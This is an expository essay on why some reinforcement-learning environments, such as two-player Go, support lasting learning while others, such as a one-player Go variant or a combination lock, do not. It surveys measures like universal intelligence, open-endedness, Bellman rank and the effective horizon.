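# Why Some Environments Produce Rich Learning and Others Do Not: The "Problem Problem" in Reinforcement Learning

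## Why Go is rich and a one-player version of it is not

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. How much it learns depends partly on the learning method and partly on its environment, the world in which it practises. Some environments keep rewarding new skill for a very long time. Others stop doing so almost at once, including some that seem enormous. In 2019, four researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind called the difficulty of producing enough good environments the "problem problem", and introduced it with a thought experiment about the board game Go.

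*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes a solitaire game in which the player places black stones on a 19 by 19 grid, trying to surround as much territory as possible. The best plan is to place stones all along the edge. Anyone who learns the game by trial and error will eventually find this plan and then have nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the white stones and the areas behind them block Black's expansion. The game is then Go, which has kept millions of people busy for millennia.

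The solitaire game is even less rich under Go's own scoring. John Tromp's web page *The game of Go* gives the ten-line version of the rules that he and Bill Taylor wrote. A player's score is the number of points (grid intersections) that hold her stones, plus the number of empty points that "reach" only her colour. An empty point reaches a colour if a path of neighbouring empty points leads from it to a stone of that colour. After Black places one stone anywhere on an empty board, the other 360 points reach only black, so Black scores 361 with a single move, while the ring along the edge takes 72 stones to earn the same score.

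Every legal solitaire game in which Black plays at least one stone ends with the maximum score, so a player who picks moves at random is already perfect. Black could spoil the score only by filling the last empty point, which would remove every stone, since stones come off the board when they have no empty point left to reach. But that would return the board to its empty starting position, and the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Under territory scoring, which is customary in Japan, enclosed empty points count and the stones around them do not, so a single stone earns 360 points and the ring earns 289. The broader argument still holds, because it requires only a best plan that a learner finds quickly.

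In two-player Go, the value of a move depends on how the opponent responds, and the opponent is trying to reduce that value. The one-player version has no opponent, but the board and the way of placing stones are the same. Size doesn't obviously explain the difference in richness either, since black stones alone can form about 10^108 patterns on the grid.

### An engineering bottleneck and the question behind it

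Leibo and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to adapt to a diverse set of complex environments. If that is right, the limit on a lone learner's intelligence rises only when someone supplies more environments, and more varied and complex ones. Laboratories had been doing this with simulated 3D worlds, where agents learned to navigate mazes, forage over rough ground and take tests of visual search and memory borrowed from psychology. Leibo and colleagues found the results impressive but thought the programme was stuck, because these agents, like the solitaire player, can become only as clever as their worlds require, and each new world takes about as much labour to build as a video game. Their glossary defines the problem problem as "the engineering problem of generating large numbers of interesting adaptive environments to support research."

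Two years later, a partly overlapping team, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), published *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. They likened building a single test environment for reinforcement learning to designing and programming a new computer game, whereas in most of machine learning, making a new test means labelling a set of images. They avoided some of this work by using the fact that one agent's behaviour is part of another agent's environment, just as White's moves are part of Black's environment in Go. They kept the physical layout of each simulated world, swapped in unfamiliar co-players that they had trained beforehand, and produced more than 80 test scenarios.

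The bottleneck remains in 2026, though the field has largely moved from 3D mazes to language models. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys earlier attempts to improve language models by having them play games. It reports that each attempt used between one and six hand-written games, and it identifies the supply of new games as the limit. *GameSmith* instead has a language model write the games. The model produced 26 new ones, and changes to the rules, board size and notation expanded the collection to 336 variants.

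This is a real engineering advance, but the admission tests establish only that a game works. They check that the game ends, that one side's gain is the other's loss, that hidden information stays hidden, that a simple bot can play it, that a second model working from the same description writes a game that behaves identically, and that the game does not duplicate an earlier one. A game as shallow as tic-tac-toe, one of the three games from which the collection grew, could pass them all. Li and colleagues find out afterwards whether practice at a game teaches much, by training a model and giving it an exam.

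The definition of the problem problem relies on the word "interesting", which a method for generating environments does not explain. Jeff Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019), published two months after the DeepMind paper, proposed having algorithms produce general AI. Clune argued that nobody is likely to work out how to program a generally intelligent agent by hand, so somebody will have to train one in the right environments. Clune would rather have algorithms find these environments, because human designers lack the time and the insight into each learner to do it themselves. But an algorithm that generates environments needs a criterion for which ones to keep, so we still have to explain which environments are interesting and why.

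### The vocabulary, with Go as the example

The *agent* is the learner, here a program that plays Black. The *environment* is the set of rules that determine what the agent can observe and do, what feedback it receives, and how the situation changes. A *task* is a goal within an environment whose rules stay fixed. Winning the game, capturing a particular group of stones and keeping a corner alive are different tasks in the same environment, but removing White creates a different environment.

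*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formal version, the Markov decision process, which has four parts:

- S, the *state space*, is the set of all situations that the environment can be in.
- A is the set of actions. In Go there are at most 362 on any turn, one for each point and one for passing.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
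- R(s, a, s′) is the *reward*, a single number that comes back after that step.

At each step the agent observes the state, acts, and receives the reward and the next state. A state in Go includes the stones on the board, whose turn it is, and whether the last move was a pass. It also includes the earlier positions, because the rules forbid repeating one. The usual reward is 0 on every move until the end, then 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

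A *policy*, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. Learning means looking for a policy with a higher expected total reward, J(π) = E[R₁ + R₂ + … ], averaged over all the games the policy might produce. In solitaire Go, with the final score as the reward, every policy that is sure to place a stone has J(π) = 361, the maximum, so learning cannot improve it.

The list above does not include White. From Black's side, White is part of P, because the next position Black sees depends on both Black's move and White's reply. As long as White plays by a fixed policy, Black faces an ordinary decision process with an optimal policy. When White learns something, P changes, and Black has a new problem to solve even though the rules are the same.

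Go is also a *zero-sum game*, meaning that what one player wins, the other loses. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains language models on such games, where the two players' rewards sum to zero (r₀ + r₁ = 0). It uses *self-play*, in which an agent plays against current or past copies of itself. In *SPIRAL*, a single policy plays both sides, so the opponent improves whenever the player does. Leibo and colleagues say self-play is attractive because it gives the agent a partner who is neither too strong nor too weak. When this works, it produces what they call an autocurriculum, a sequence of challenges that arises because the learners keep adapting to one another.

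Self-play reward doesn't show whether an agent is improving at a zero-sum game, because the average over both players is always zero, for beginners and champions alike. Its improvement can be measured only by playing it against a different opponent, such as an older copy of itself, another program or a human.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that produces it. A checkerboard pattern on the Go grid has low complexity, because a couple of loops will draw it. For a pattern made by 361 coin flips, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the list of flips. The rules of Go are simple by this measure. They fit in ten lines of English, and Tromp also gives them as a computer program. The solitaire rules are about as short, so the length of the rules does not distinguish the two games.

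Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long a program takes to run. A short program could play Go perfectly by following every legal continuation to its end and working backwards, though no computer would ever finish running it. Perfect play therefore has low Kolmogorov complexity, but that doesn't help a learner with limited computing time.

### Three things that "rich" can mean

People who call an environment rich may mean any of three properties. One is *room for improvement*, or how long a learner can keep finding better policies. In solitaire Go, the learner has only one move to learn. Two-player Go offers far more room, and Leibo and colleagues cite the example of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the game by self-play alone. During training it rediscovered several of the standard corner sequences that human experts use, and later dropped some of them in favour of new variations.

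Another is *learned structure*, meaning how much reusable regularity a learner takes in from the environment. It is easy to confuse with room for improvement, but a game can have room for improvement without any structure to learn. Suppose someone flips a coin to colour each of the board's 361 intersections black or white, keeps the pattern secret, and gives the learner one point of reward for every intersection it colours correctly. Random guessing scores around 180. The learner can reach 361 by changing one colour at a time and watching the score, but it ends up with only a list of coin flips. No part of the list helps to predict another part, and the list is useless for any other pattern.

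The last is *transfer*, how far what an agent learned in one environment helps in others. Go programs do badly here. AlphaGo Zero's policy takes in a Go position and outputs a Go move, so it is of no use even for chess. Leibo and colleagues note that a policy cannot move between their own simulated worlds when the observations and actions differ. Transfer therefore depends on the format of a program's inputs and outputs as much as on its knowledge, and a program may have learned a lot of structure that it has no way to apply elsewhere.

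Language models avoid the socket problem because they receive every game as text and return every move as text, and training on a game with little room for improvement can still make them better at other tasks. Kuhn poker is a simplified poker game with two players, three cards and a single round of betting. Harold Kuhn worked out its optimal strategies in 1950, and they are short enough to fit on an index card. Yet when Liu and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by self-play on Kuhn poker alone, its average over eight benchmarks, mostly of mathematics, rose from 34.0 to 43.4. Adding tic-tac-toe and a simple negotiation game brought it to 44.5. Training the model to imitate a larger model's recorded Kuhn poker games gave only 37.4, so playing the game seems to have helped beyond just seeing it.

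The nine-point gain in maths from Kuhn poker probably came from the model using reasoning habits it already had more often. Liu and colleagues found habits in its written reasoning that appear in both the games and the maths problems, such as working through cases one by one and calculating expected values. A model that has read a large part of the internet has met these habits before. If this explanation is right, most of the structure came from the text and little from the game. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been further trained to follow instructions, gained only 2.0 points from all three games, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

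The GameSmith experiments support the same conclusion. Li and colleagues trained the same small model to imitate a larger one. Before training, the small model scored 45.5 on 13 benchmarks. Imitating the larger model's play on the three original games raised the score to 60.6. Imitating the same amount of the larger model's reasoning on material without games raised it to 60.8, and imitating its play on the enlarged collection of games raised it to 62.5. More kinds of game helped, but any of the three training sets produced most of the gain, so a transfer score reflects the learner and its teacher at least as much as the environment.

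Go, Kuhn poker and the coin-flip pattern rank differently depending on whether they are compared by room for improvement, learned structure or transfer. Evidence for one of these properties is weak evidence for the other two, so each result below is labeled with the property it concerns.

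## The case for studying environments as a variable, and the objections

If intelligence is the ability to do well in many environments, measuring it requires deciding which environments to include and how much weight to give each. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid an arbitrary selection by including every environment that a computer could simulate. Most of their critics accept the general idea but object to the weights.

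### A score summed over every environment

Legg and Hutter define the "universal intelligence" of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
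- E contains all environments that a program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1. The goal needs no term of its own, because the reward defines it.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, measured in bits.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment gets a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about a millionth.

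Infinitely many environments cannot all have the same positive weight, because the total would be infinite. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, as part of intelligence. They describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets a note for each yes until the thirteenth round, when saying yes gets them shot. A sensible player will have noticed the pattern by then and will say yes, while a player who missed it might say no and live. Legg and Hutter want a measure that still favours the sensible player. Weighting by simplicity does so on average, because an environment in which the pattern continues has a shorter description than one with an exception in round thirteen.

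They distinguish complexity from difficulty. An environment could have intricate relations between actions and observations, and so a long description, yet give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. A difficult environment can also have a short description. Go against a perfect opponent is one example, because perfect Go play has low Kolmogorov complexity. Solitaire Go has an even shorter description because it needs no opponent, so it gets more weight than the two-player game, although an agent can learn almost nothing from it.

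### What the weights favour

José Hernández-Orallo's survey *AI Evaluation* (2014) lists several problems with this scheme. Nobody can compute K exactly, and the formula ignores computing time. Most environments in the sum also can't be used to tell agents apart, because every agent gets the same score, "dies", or gets stuck after a few steps.

An environment that gives every agent the same reward adds the same amount to every score, so it can't change the ranking. The ranking depends on environments where agents receive different rewards, and the shortest of these carry the largest individual weights. Legg and Hutter describe one that rewards an agent only when its action differs from its previous action. An agent that keeps track of its last two actions can learn to alternate, while one that reacts only to the latest observation cannot. *On more realistic environment distributions for defining,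 evaluating and developing intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) points out that a very simple program can beat the smartest human at many simple tasks. A score dominated by such tasks could rank simple programs above people.

Trivial environments may not dominate the sum as clearly as the formula suggests. Legg and Hutter expect short programs to contribute by far the most, and an environment that needs 30 more bits than another gets only about a billionth of its weight. But up to a billion times as many descriptions exist at that length, so the combined weight of environments falls much more slowly with length than the weight of each one.

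The weights also depend on the programming language used to write the descriptions. Take any language and change it so that the program "0" means Go against one particular opponent, and a program that starts with "1" means "run the rest in the old language". Go now has a complexity of one bit and a weight of one half, and all other environments together share at most the other half. A program that always beats that opponent and fails at everything else scores at least 0.5, which is the most a learner can score if it fails at Go but does superbly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the language can reorder agents. They suggest allowing only very simple languages, which would rule out the modified one, but say that nobody has found an elegant solution.

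Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also object that a randomly generated program will almost never contain another agent, so the sum nearly ignores opponents and partners. They liken this to defining intelligence for agents on Mars. The objection bears directly on Go. Their alternative, the Darwin-Wallace distribution, puts several randomly generated agents into a randomly generated world and lets them act. At each step, agents with lower average reward are more likely to die. New agents replace the dead, and occasionally a new world replaces the old one while the agents stay, which favours adaptable agents over specialists. The longer this runs, the more capable the agents a newcomer is tested with. They concede that nobody could run the full procedure, so they propose building each level of a test out of agents that passed the level below.

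Some critics reject the reason for the weights altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and performance in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The argument that survives all these disputes is short:

1. An agent's general intelligence is its performance across environments, with some weight on each.
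2. Two agents with different strengths can change places when the weights change.
3. Nothing about the agents themselves fixes the weights.

So a claim that one agent is more generally intelligent than another depends on a choice of environments, and that choice needs a defence.

### Arguments for a research programme

Anyone who wants to build an intelligent agent faces the same choice. Clune's *AI-GAs* divides the automatic production of general AI into three "pillars": searching for network architectures, searching for learning algorithms, and generating effective learning environments. Clune's case for the environments pillar runs roughly as follows:

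1. In computer vision and elsewhere, learned components have replaced hand-designed ones once there was enough data and computing power.
2. Evolution is a very simple algorithm, and under the right conditions it produced the human mind.
3. Researchers have studied the conditions for learning much less than they have studied architectures and learning algorithms.

Clune concludes that the field should move a substantial share of its effort to this approach, and expects more history-making discoveries from environments than from the other two pillars. Evolution shows that some set of conditions can produce intelligence, but it is a single case, it took what Clune calls unfathomable amounts of computation, and it doesn't show which features of the Earth mattered. Clune's research programme therefore includes finding out which conditions are necessary for intelligence, which are sufficient and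 which only speed up its emergence.

*General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) argues that to become steadily more general, an agent has to explore the space of environments as well as the inside of each one. In reinforcement learning, exploration usually means trying unfamiliar actions inside a given environment. This changes which of the simulator's possible experiences an agent has, and how often, but cannot add any that the simulator is unable to produce. An agent in a fixed simulator will therefore eventually stop learning. Adjustable settings only delay this, because a generator that can make endless mazes still can't make anything else.

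Jiang and colleagues propose choosing each new environment m for an agent with policy π by maximising a score. Its main term is learning potential, C(m, π), which is high when the agent does not yet fully succeed but can improve efficiently. They add a bonus for environments unlike those already found, and subtract a penalty for environments unlike the real tasks people care about. Without the penalty, the search could go on forever and produce nothing useful. They note, for example, that an agent that can do anything in Minecraft still can't drive a car.

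A lot depends on how soon a fixed environment stops offering room for improvement. This can take a very long time. The rules of Go are fixed, and people have been improving at it for millennia. The argument for exploring many environments is stronger when it comes to transfer, because skill at Go carries over poorly to other tasks.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define what it would mean for a process not to run out. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be aircraft designs or the successive policies of a Go program. An observer watches and predicts later artifacts from earlier ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T from everything up to time t. The system is *open-ended* for that observer if it meets two conditions:

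- Novelty: for any t and any later artifact T, there is a still later artifact T′ with a larger expected error, E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. An observer who stops learning will keep meeting things that are harder to predict.
- Learnability: seeing more of the sequence always helps, so E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

A television showing random noise fails the novelty condition, because an observer soon learns the statistics of the noise and then has nothing more to learn. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary, unrelated channels, it fails the learnability condition, because past channels don't help predict the next one. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, meets both conditions for human observers. It wins with moves that professionals would consider improbable. People who study its play do better against it, but as its training continues, it finds policies that still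 beat them. Hughes and colleagues class it as open-ended but narrow. Their definition covers room for improvement and a form of learned structure, but an open-ended system need not produce any transfer.

*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field still neglects environments. It says that researchers often pick an environment because it is popular, and that most reviews focus on architectures and optimisation and treat environments as secondary. In 2014, *AI Evaluation* made a similar criticism of how machine-learning researchers used datasets. They usually tested a method on 10 or 20 datasets from a public collection, and could choose those that suited the method.

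Luo and colleagues used software to process a large body of literature, evaluated 2,183 papers and selected more than 200 "milestone" environments for closer study. They classified these along seven dimensions, including the number of agents, what an agent can observe, the form of its actions and rewards, and the abilities it needs, such as memory or planning. They treat the state space, the actions and the way states change as part of the environment, and the reward as part of the task. In their account, the field has split into a branch built on language models and a branch focused on generalising within specific domains. They also argue that past progress in reinforcement learning was driven by increasingly complex environments as well as better methods.

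A survey of this kind is good evidence of what researchers use, but much weaker evidence of what causes learning, because algorithms and computers improved while environments became more complex. Milestones are also mostly environments that became well known, so a sample of them provides little evidence of what agents would have learned in unpopular ones.

### Objections and replies

Some researchers think the real world makes designed environments unnecessary. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's 2024 *big world hypothesis* is that in many decision problems the environment is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. The agent cannot observe all of it or store the best action for every situation, so it has to approximate and keep learning. David Silver and Sutton's 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* describes future agents that learn from long streams of their own interaction with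 the world, with rewards based on real measurements. A fitness assistant, for example, might learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and step count. If the world is always too big for the agent, the agent will always have more to learn, and building more environments looks like wasted effort.

Jiang and colleagues agree in part, since they name the Internet and the physical world as candidate training grounds. But learning by trial and error takes many trials, which are expensive and sometimes dangerous in reality, while simulators can supply billions of steps in a few hours. They also argue that a large world doesn't guarantee varied experience. Suppose a shopping assistant finds good deals on Amazon. It visits Amazon more often, collects more data about Amazon's pages, gets better at using them, and eventually stops visiting other sites, so it no longer learns from the rest of the web.

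The two sides disagree about whether an agent will find the instructive parts of a big world without someone arranging for it to do so. The number of environments is not really the issue, because any collection of them can be treated as a single large environment whose state includes a label for the current one, as Jiang and colleagues mention in a footnote.

Another objection is that algorithms and computing power matter more. Go partly supports this, since its rules stayed the same while programs went from weak to superhuman. Sutton has argued that simple methods able to use huge amounts of computation tend to work best in the long run. Clune uses the same argument to support studying environments, because a process that generates its own environments can use as much computation as anyone can supply. Jiang and colleagues reply that even a perfect learning method would be limited by its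 training data.

The clearest case that Hughes and colleagues discuss does not settle whether the environment or the agent limits learning. AdA is a DeepMind agent that trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants. After about a month, it produced less and less that was new, which they attribute to limits on both the richness of the tasks and the size of its neural network. Either a larger network or a richer world might have delayed the slowdown.

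Another objection is that language models may already have the generality that designed environments promise, because they are trained on text recording what billions of people learned in a very rich environment. The gains from Kuhn poker, for example, may draw on abilities the model already had from text. Jiang and colleagues answer that any fixed dataset is incomplete and goes out of date. Hughes and colleagues add that a system that keeps making discoveries has to test its ideas against some source of evidence, which a fixed collection of text does not provide. They regard pre-training and open-ended learning as complementary, with pre-training giving a model a sense of what people find interesting. Both replies address models trained once on fixed data. Laboratories now also train language models by reinforcement learning across many environments, and it remains unclear how much this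 adds to what a model learned from text.

The last objection is that no environment is rich in itself. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could learn nothing from the designs, an engineering student could learn a great deal, and a superintelligent alien might find nothing new in them. Jiang and colleagues likewise define learning potential relative to the current policy, and say that it doesn't carry over from one training run to another. If richness depends on the learner, there may be no property of environments to study.

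Psychologists who design tests have dealt with a similar problem for decades. In *item response theory*, as *AI Evaluation* explains, the probability that a person of ability θ answers a question correctly is

p(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates people near that level, and c is the chance of guessing right. On a question with four options, c is 0.25, and someone whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time. The result depends on the person, but a, b and c belong to the question, and testers can estimate them from a stated population. Someone studying environments could do the same for a stated population of learners.

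This works only if the learners are similar enough for one scale to fit. *AI Evaluation* describes an experiment that gave humans and Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, the same test in generated environments. The results were consistent within each group but made less sense when put together. The test was a simplified early version, so the results might reflect its flaws more than a deep difference between the learners.

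### What each position predicts

One experiment could distinguish between several of these views. Researchers would train a range of learners in a range of environments, one pairing at a time and with equal computing budgets, and record how long each learner keeps improving and how well it then does on unfamiliar tasks. If environments deserve study as a variable, results should differ greatly between environments, and those differences should persist when the learner changes. Measurements of a new environment should also roughly predict how it will compare with the others.

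If algorithms and scale matter most, most of the variation in results should come from differences between learners. Better methods and larger networks should help in almost every environment, and the gaps between environments should shrink as learners grow. If generality comes from language pre-training, pre-trained models should do about equally well on unfamiliar tasks whichever environment they are then trained in, and networks without pre-training should transfer little from any environment. If an environment is rich only relative to a learner, the ranking of environments by richness should change from one kind of learner to another.

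Testing the plateau argument requires a longer training run. Jiang and colleagues' reasoning implies that an agent in a fixed simulator will level off, even with a larger network and more computation, and will start improving again when it gets new kinds of environment. The big world hypothesis suggests that an agent learning continually from the web or the physical world, without anyone selecting what it learns from, should keep improving after agents in designed environments have stopped.

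Legg and Hutter expect that switching from one simple programming language to another will make only a minor difference to their measure for highly intelligent machines. Researchers could test this prediction by sampling environments from several such languages.

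## Theory: why the number of states does not explain richness

The numbers of states in Go and chess are known well enough to test whether environments with very many states are rich.

In solitaire Go, each of the 361 points is either empty or black, so there are 2^361 arrangements, or about 4.7 × 10^108. All of them are legal except the completely full board. In two-player Go, a point can also be white, so there are 3^361 arrangements, or about 1.74 × 10^172. About 2.08 × 10^170 of these, or 1.2%, are legal, according to the online encyclopedia MathWorld, which credits John Tromp with finding the exact number in January 2016.

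Chess has far fewer positions. In *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 × 10^44*, Tromp (2025) estimates the number from 2 million positions drawn at random from a set of about 8.7 × 10^45 that contains every legal one. For each sampled position, Tromp and several helpers looked for either a game that leads to it or a proof that no game can. About 5.5% were legal, which gives 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions with a margin of error below 1%.

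Solitaire Go therefore has about 10^64 times as many positions as chess. Yet people have kept getting better at chess for centuries, while a random player is already perfect at solitaire Go. Solitaire Go, the poor game, falls between chess and Go in size, and both of those are rich, so no cut-off in size separates the rich games from the poor one.

Irrelevant details can also inflate the number of states. Adding a panel of 1,000 randomly flashing lights beside a tic-tac-toe board multiplies the game's states by about 10^301, giving it far more states than Go has positions. The player has nothing new to learn, because the lights affect neither the moves nor the result.

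### Counting games instead of positions

Another common measure is the size of the *game tree*. The tree starts at the opening position and has a branch for every possible move, so each path from the root to a tip is one complete game. Its size measures the work a program would do to examine every line of play separately.

Solitaire Go is even larger by this measure. Black can place 360 stones in about 1.4 × 10^768 different orders, all of which end with the maximum score. Claude Shannon's 1950 estimate of the number of chess games of typical length was 10^120.

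A game tree is large partly because it counts the same position once for every route that leads to it. Go on a 2 by 2 board has 386,356,909,593 possible games, but it has only 57 legal positions and anyone could master it quickly.

### What complexity classes measure

Computer scientists also sort games into *complexity classes*, according to how quickly the time or memory needed to solve a game grows with the size of the board. A game is in the class P if some algorithm can find the winner from any position in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the board's width n, such as n³. PSPACE limits memory instead of time in the same way. EXPTIME allows the time to grow exponentially.

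Deciding who wins from a given Go position on an n by n board is EXPTIME-complete, at least under the Japanese rule on repeated positions. This means that the problem is in EXPTIME and that every other problem in EXPTIME can be translated efficiently into it. No algorithm can solve it in polynomial time.

That result is about a family of boards that grows without limit. A single board has finitely many positions, so in principle a player could look up the best move for each one in a table. The table for 19 by 19 Go could not fit in the universe, but the definition of the class puts no limit on the table's size. By that definition, 9 by 9 Go, 19 by 19 Go and solitaire Go on any fixed board are equally easy.

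Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues (2015) make this objection in *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model*. They add that an arbitrary board size makes no sense for some games, such as chess, and that the size of the state space doesn't show whether a game takes long to learn. They prefer to measure strategic depth, the number of skill levels among a stated set of players.

Complexity classes also describe how much time or memory an algorithm that already knows the rules needs for perfect play in the worst case. A learner spends most of its time far from perfect play. The game of Nim, in which players take objects from heaps, has a quick formula for perfect play, yet programs that learn by self-play struggle with large versions of it.

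### A tiny environment that is very hard

An environment with few states can be extremely hard to learn. Suppose a combination lock has two buttons and opens after 30 correct presses in a row. A wrong press ends the attempt and sends the agent back to the start. The only reward is 1 for opening the lock. This environment has just 31 states, one for each number of correct presses from 0 to 30.

An agent that presses at random opens the lock on one attempt in 2^30, or about one in a billion. Since most attempts fail within a press or two, it needs about 2.1 billion presses on average, which would take 68 years at one press per second.

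A more careful agent, which sees how far it has got and remembers which press sent it back, can open the lock in minutes. There are only two buttons, so each mistake reveals the correct press at that point. The agent therefore makes at most 30 mistakes and opens the lock by the 31st attempt, after no more than 495 presses. The same lock is millions of times harder for one learner than for the other.

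If the lock gives no sign of a mistake until after all 30 presses, being careful helps very little. The agent has to try one code after another and needs about 537 million attempts for a 50% chance of success.

### Bellman rank

The careful agent kept a separate note for each state. This works for 31 states but not for 10^170, so a learner in a large environment has to apply what it learns in one state to others. *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (Conserva, Sasso and Rauber, 2025) gives the example of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a road. An agent that learns to avoid cars in one lane can use that knowledge in the others.

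*Bellman rank* is one attempt to measure difficulty for learners that generalise. In *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*, Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016) consider a learner that starts with a set of candidate value functions. Each candidate predicts how much reward is still to come after any observation and action. If a candidate is correct, its prediction now should equal the next reward plus its prediction one step later. The average mismatch, called the Bellman error, depends on the situations in which the learner tests the candidate, and therefore on the policy that brought the learner there.

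We can arrange the Bellman errors in a table for each time step, with a row for every candidate and a column for every policy that the learner might use to reach that step. The rank of a table is the smallest number of columns from which we can calculate all the others by scaling and adding. The Bellman rank is the largest rank among these tables. If it is 5, then at any time step, five well-chosen policies are enough to reveal every inconsistency that any of the policies could reveal.

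The Bellman rank is never larger than the number of states, and it can be far smaller than the number of observations. Take a robot that moves around a 10 by 10 grid and chooses its actions from its current camera image. The camera might produce billions of different images, but the rank is at most 100, because there are only 100 places to be. Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that their algorithm, OLIVE, finds a nearly optimal policy in a number of episodes that grows roughly as

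M² · H³ · K · log(N) / ε²

where M is the Bellman rank, H the number of steps in an episode, K the number of actions, N the number of candidates and ε the shortfall from the best policy that the user will accept. The number of possible images does not appear. The guarantee requires at least one of the candidates to be right, or nearly so.

Bellman rank measures how hard an environment is to explore, not how much there is to learn in it. For example, an agent might see a photograph and receive a reward if it correctly names the object shown. Each episode has one decision, so the Bellman rank is 1, the lowest possible for a problem with anything to learn. Yet naming the objects takes a great deal of visual knowledge. That knowledge affects the formula only through log(N), because the set of candidates must be large to include a good one.

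*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several measures that theorists derived from Bellman rank between 2017 and 2021, including witness rank, the Bellman-Eluder dimension and bilinear rank. All of them replace the number of states with quantities that can be much smaller.

These measures are hard to use on real environments. OLIVE has to go through every candidate one by one, which is infeasible for neural networks. Conserva and colleagues note that the related eluder dimension can be exponentially large even for a shallow neural network, so all the commonly used environments would be infinitely hard by that measure. A more general measure, the decision-estimation coefficient, may be finite for them, but nobody can compute it in practice.

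### The effective horizon

Most practical algorithms explore largely at random, like the agent that needs a billion attempts at the lock, but they often succeed anyway. Their success is a puzzle for this kind of theory, and Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) try to explain it in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*.

Laidlaw and colleagues assembled 155 deterministic environments, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. The collection includes 67 Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen, a set of procedurally generated games, and 33 small grid worlds. Some of the games are shortened so that episodes last between 10 and 200 steps. A program listed every state of each environment, from a few dozen to tens of millions, so they could calculate the theoretical measures exactly instead of estimating them.

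They found that in about two-thirds of the environments, an agent can play perfectly by always choosing the action that would lead to the most reward on average if it played randomly from then on. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, found an optimal policy in 95 of the 155 environments, and this simple rule is optimal in 80 of those 95. The rule is optimal in only 24 of the 60 environments where PPO failed.

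Laidlaw and colleagues turned the question into an algorithm called GORP, for "greedy over random policy". At each time step it does the following:

1. List every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. For each sequence, play m episodes that begin with the actions already chosen, continue with the sequence and finish at random.
3. Average the rewards, find the best sequence and keep only its first action.

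With A possible actions and episodes of T steps, this takes about T² · A^k · m steps of experience. The *effective horizon* combines k and m into one number:

H = min over k of (k + log_A m_k)

where m_k is the smallest number of episodes per sequence that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The total cost is then T² · A^H, so H is roughly how many steps of thorough search the environment demands. H here is not the episode length that appears in OLIVE's formula.

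For the lock, H is about 30, the full length of the code, because random play almost never finds the reward. If every correct press earned a reward of 1, the effective horizon would fall to about 6, ignoring constants and smaller terms. The states, the buttons and the code would be the same, so the number of states can't explain the change.

The same is true of Freeway, a real game. With three actions available at each step, its first 50 steps allow about 7 × 10^23 action sequences, and an agent that had to search through them would need around 10^25 steps. But its effective horizon is at most 10.2, and both PPO and DQN, another standard algorithm, solve the game in under 1.5 million steps.

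The table compares several predictors of PPO's results. The correlations cover only the environments that PPO solved. They measure how closely each predictor's ranking of those environments matches their ranking by how much experience PPO needed.

| Predictor | Rank correlation with PPO's learning time | Accuracy in predicting whether PPO succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of action sequences | 0.24 | 63% |
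| Number of states (S · A · T) | 0.26 | 67% |
| Effective horizon (T² · A^H) | 0.81 | 86% |
| DQN's learning time | 0.77 | 85% |

Always predicting success would be right 61% of the time, so the number of states adds very little predictive power. The effective horizon predicts PPO's results about as well as another learning algorithm's results do.

The lock helps explain why the number of states is such a poor predictor. The formula S · A · T gives 31 × 2 × 30 = 1,860 presses, which is about four times the careful agent's 495 but about a million times too low for an agent that presses at random. A bound based on the number of states assumes that the learner explores systematically, which PPO and DQN do not do.

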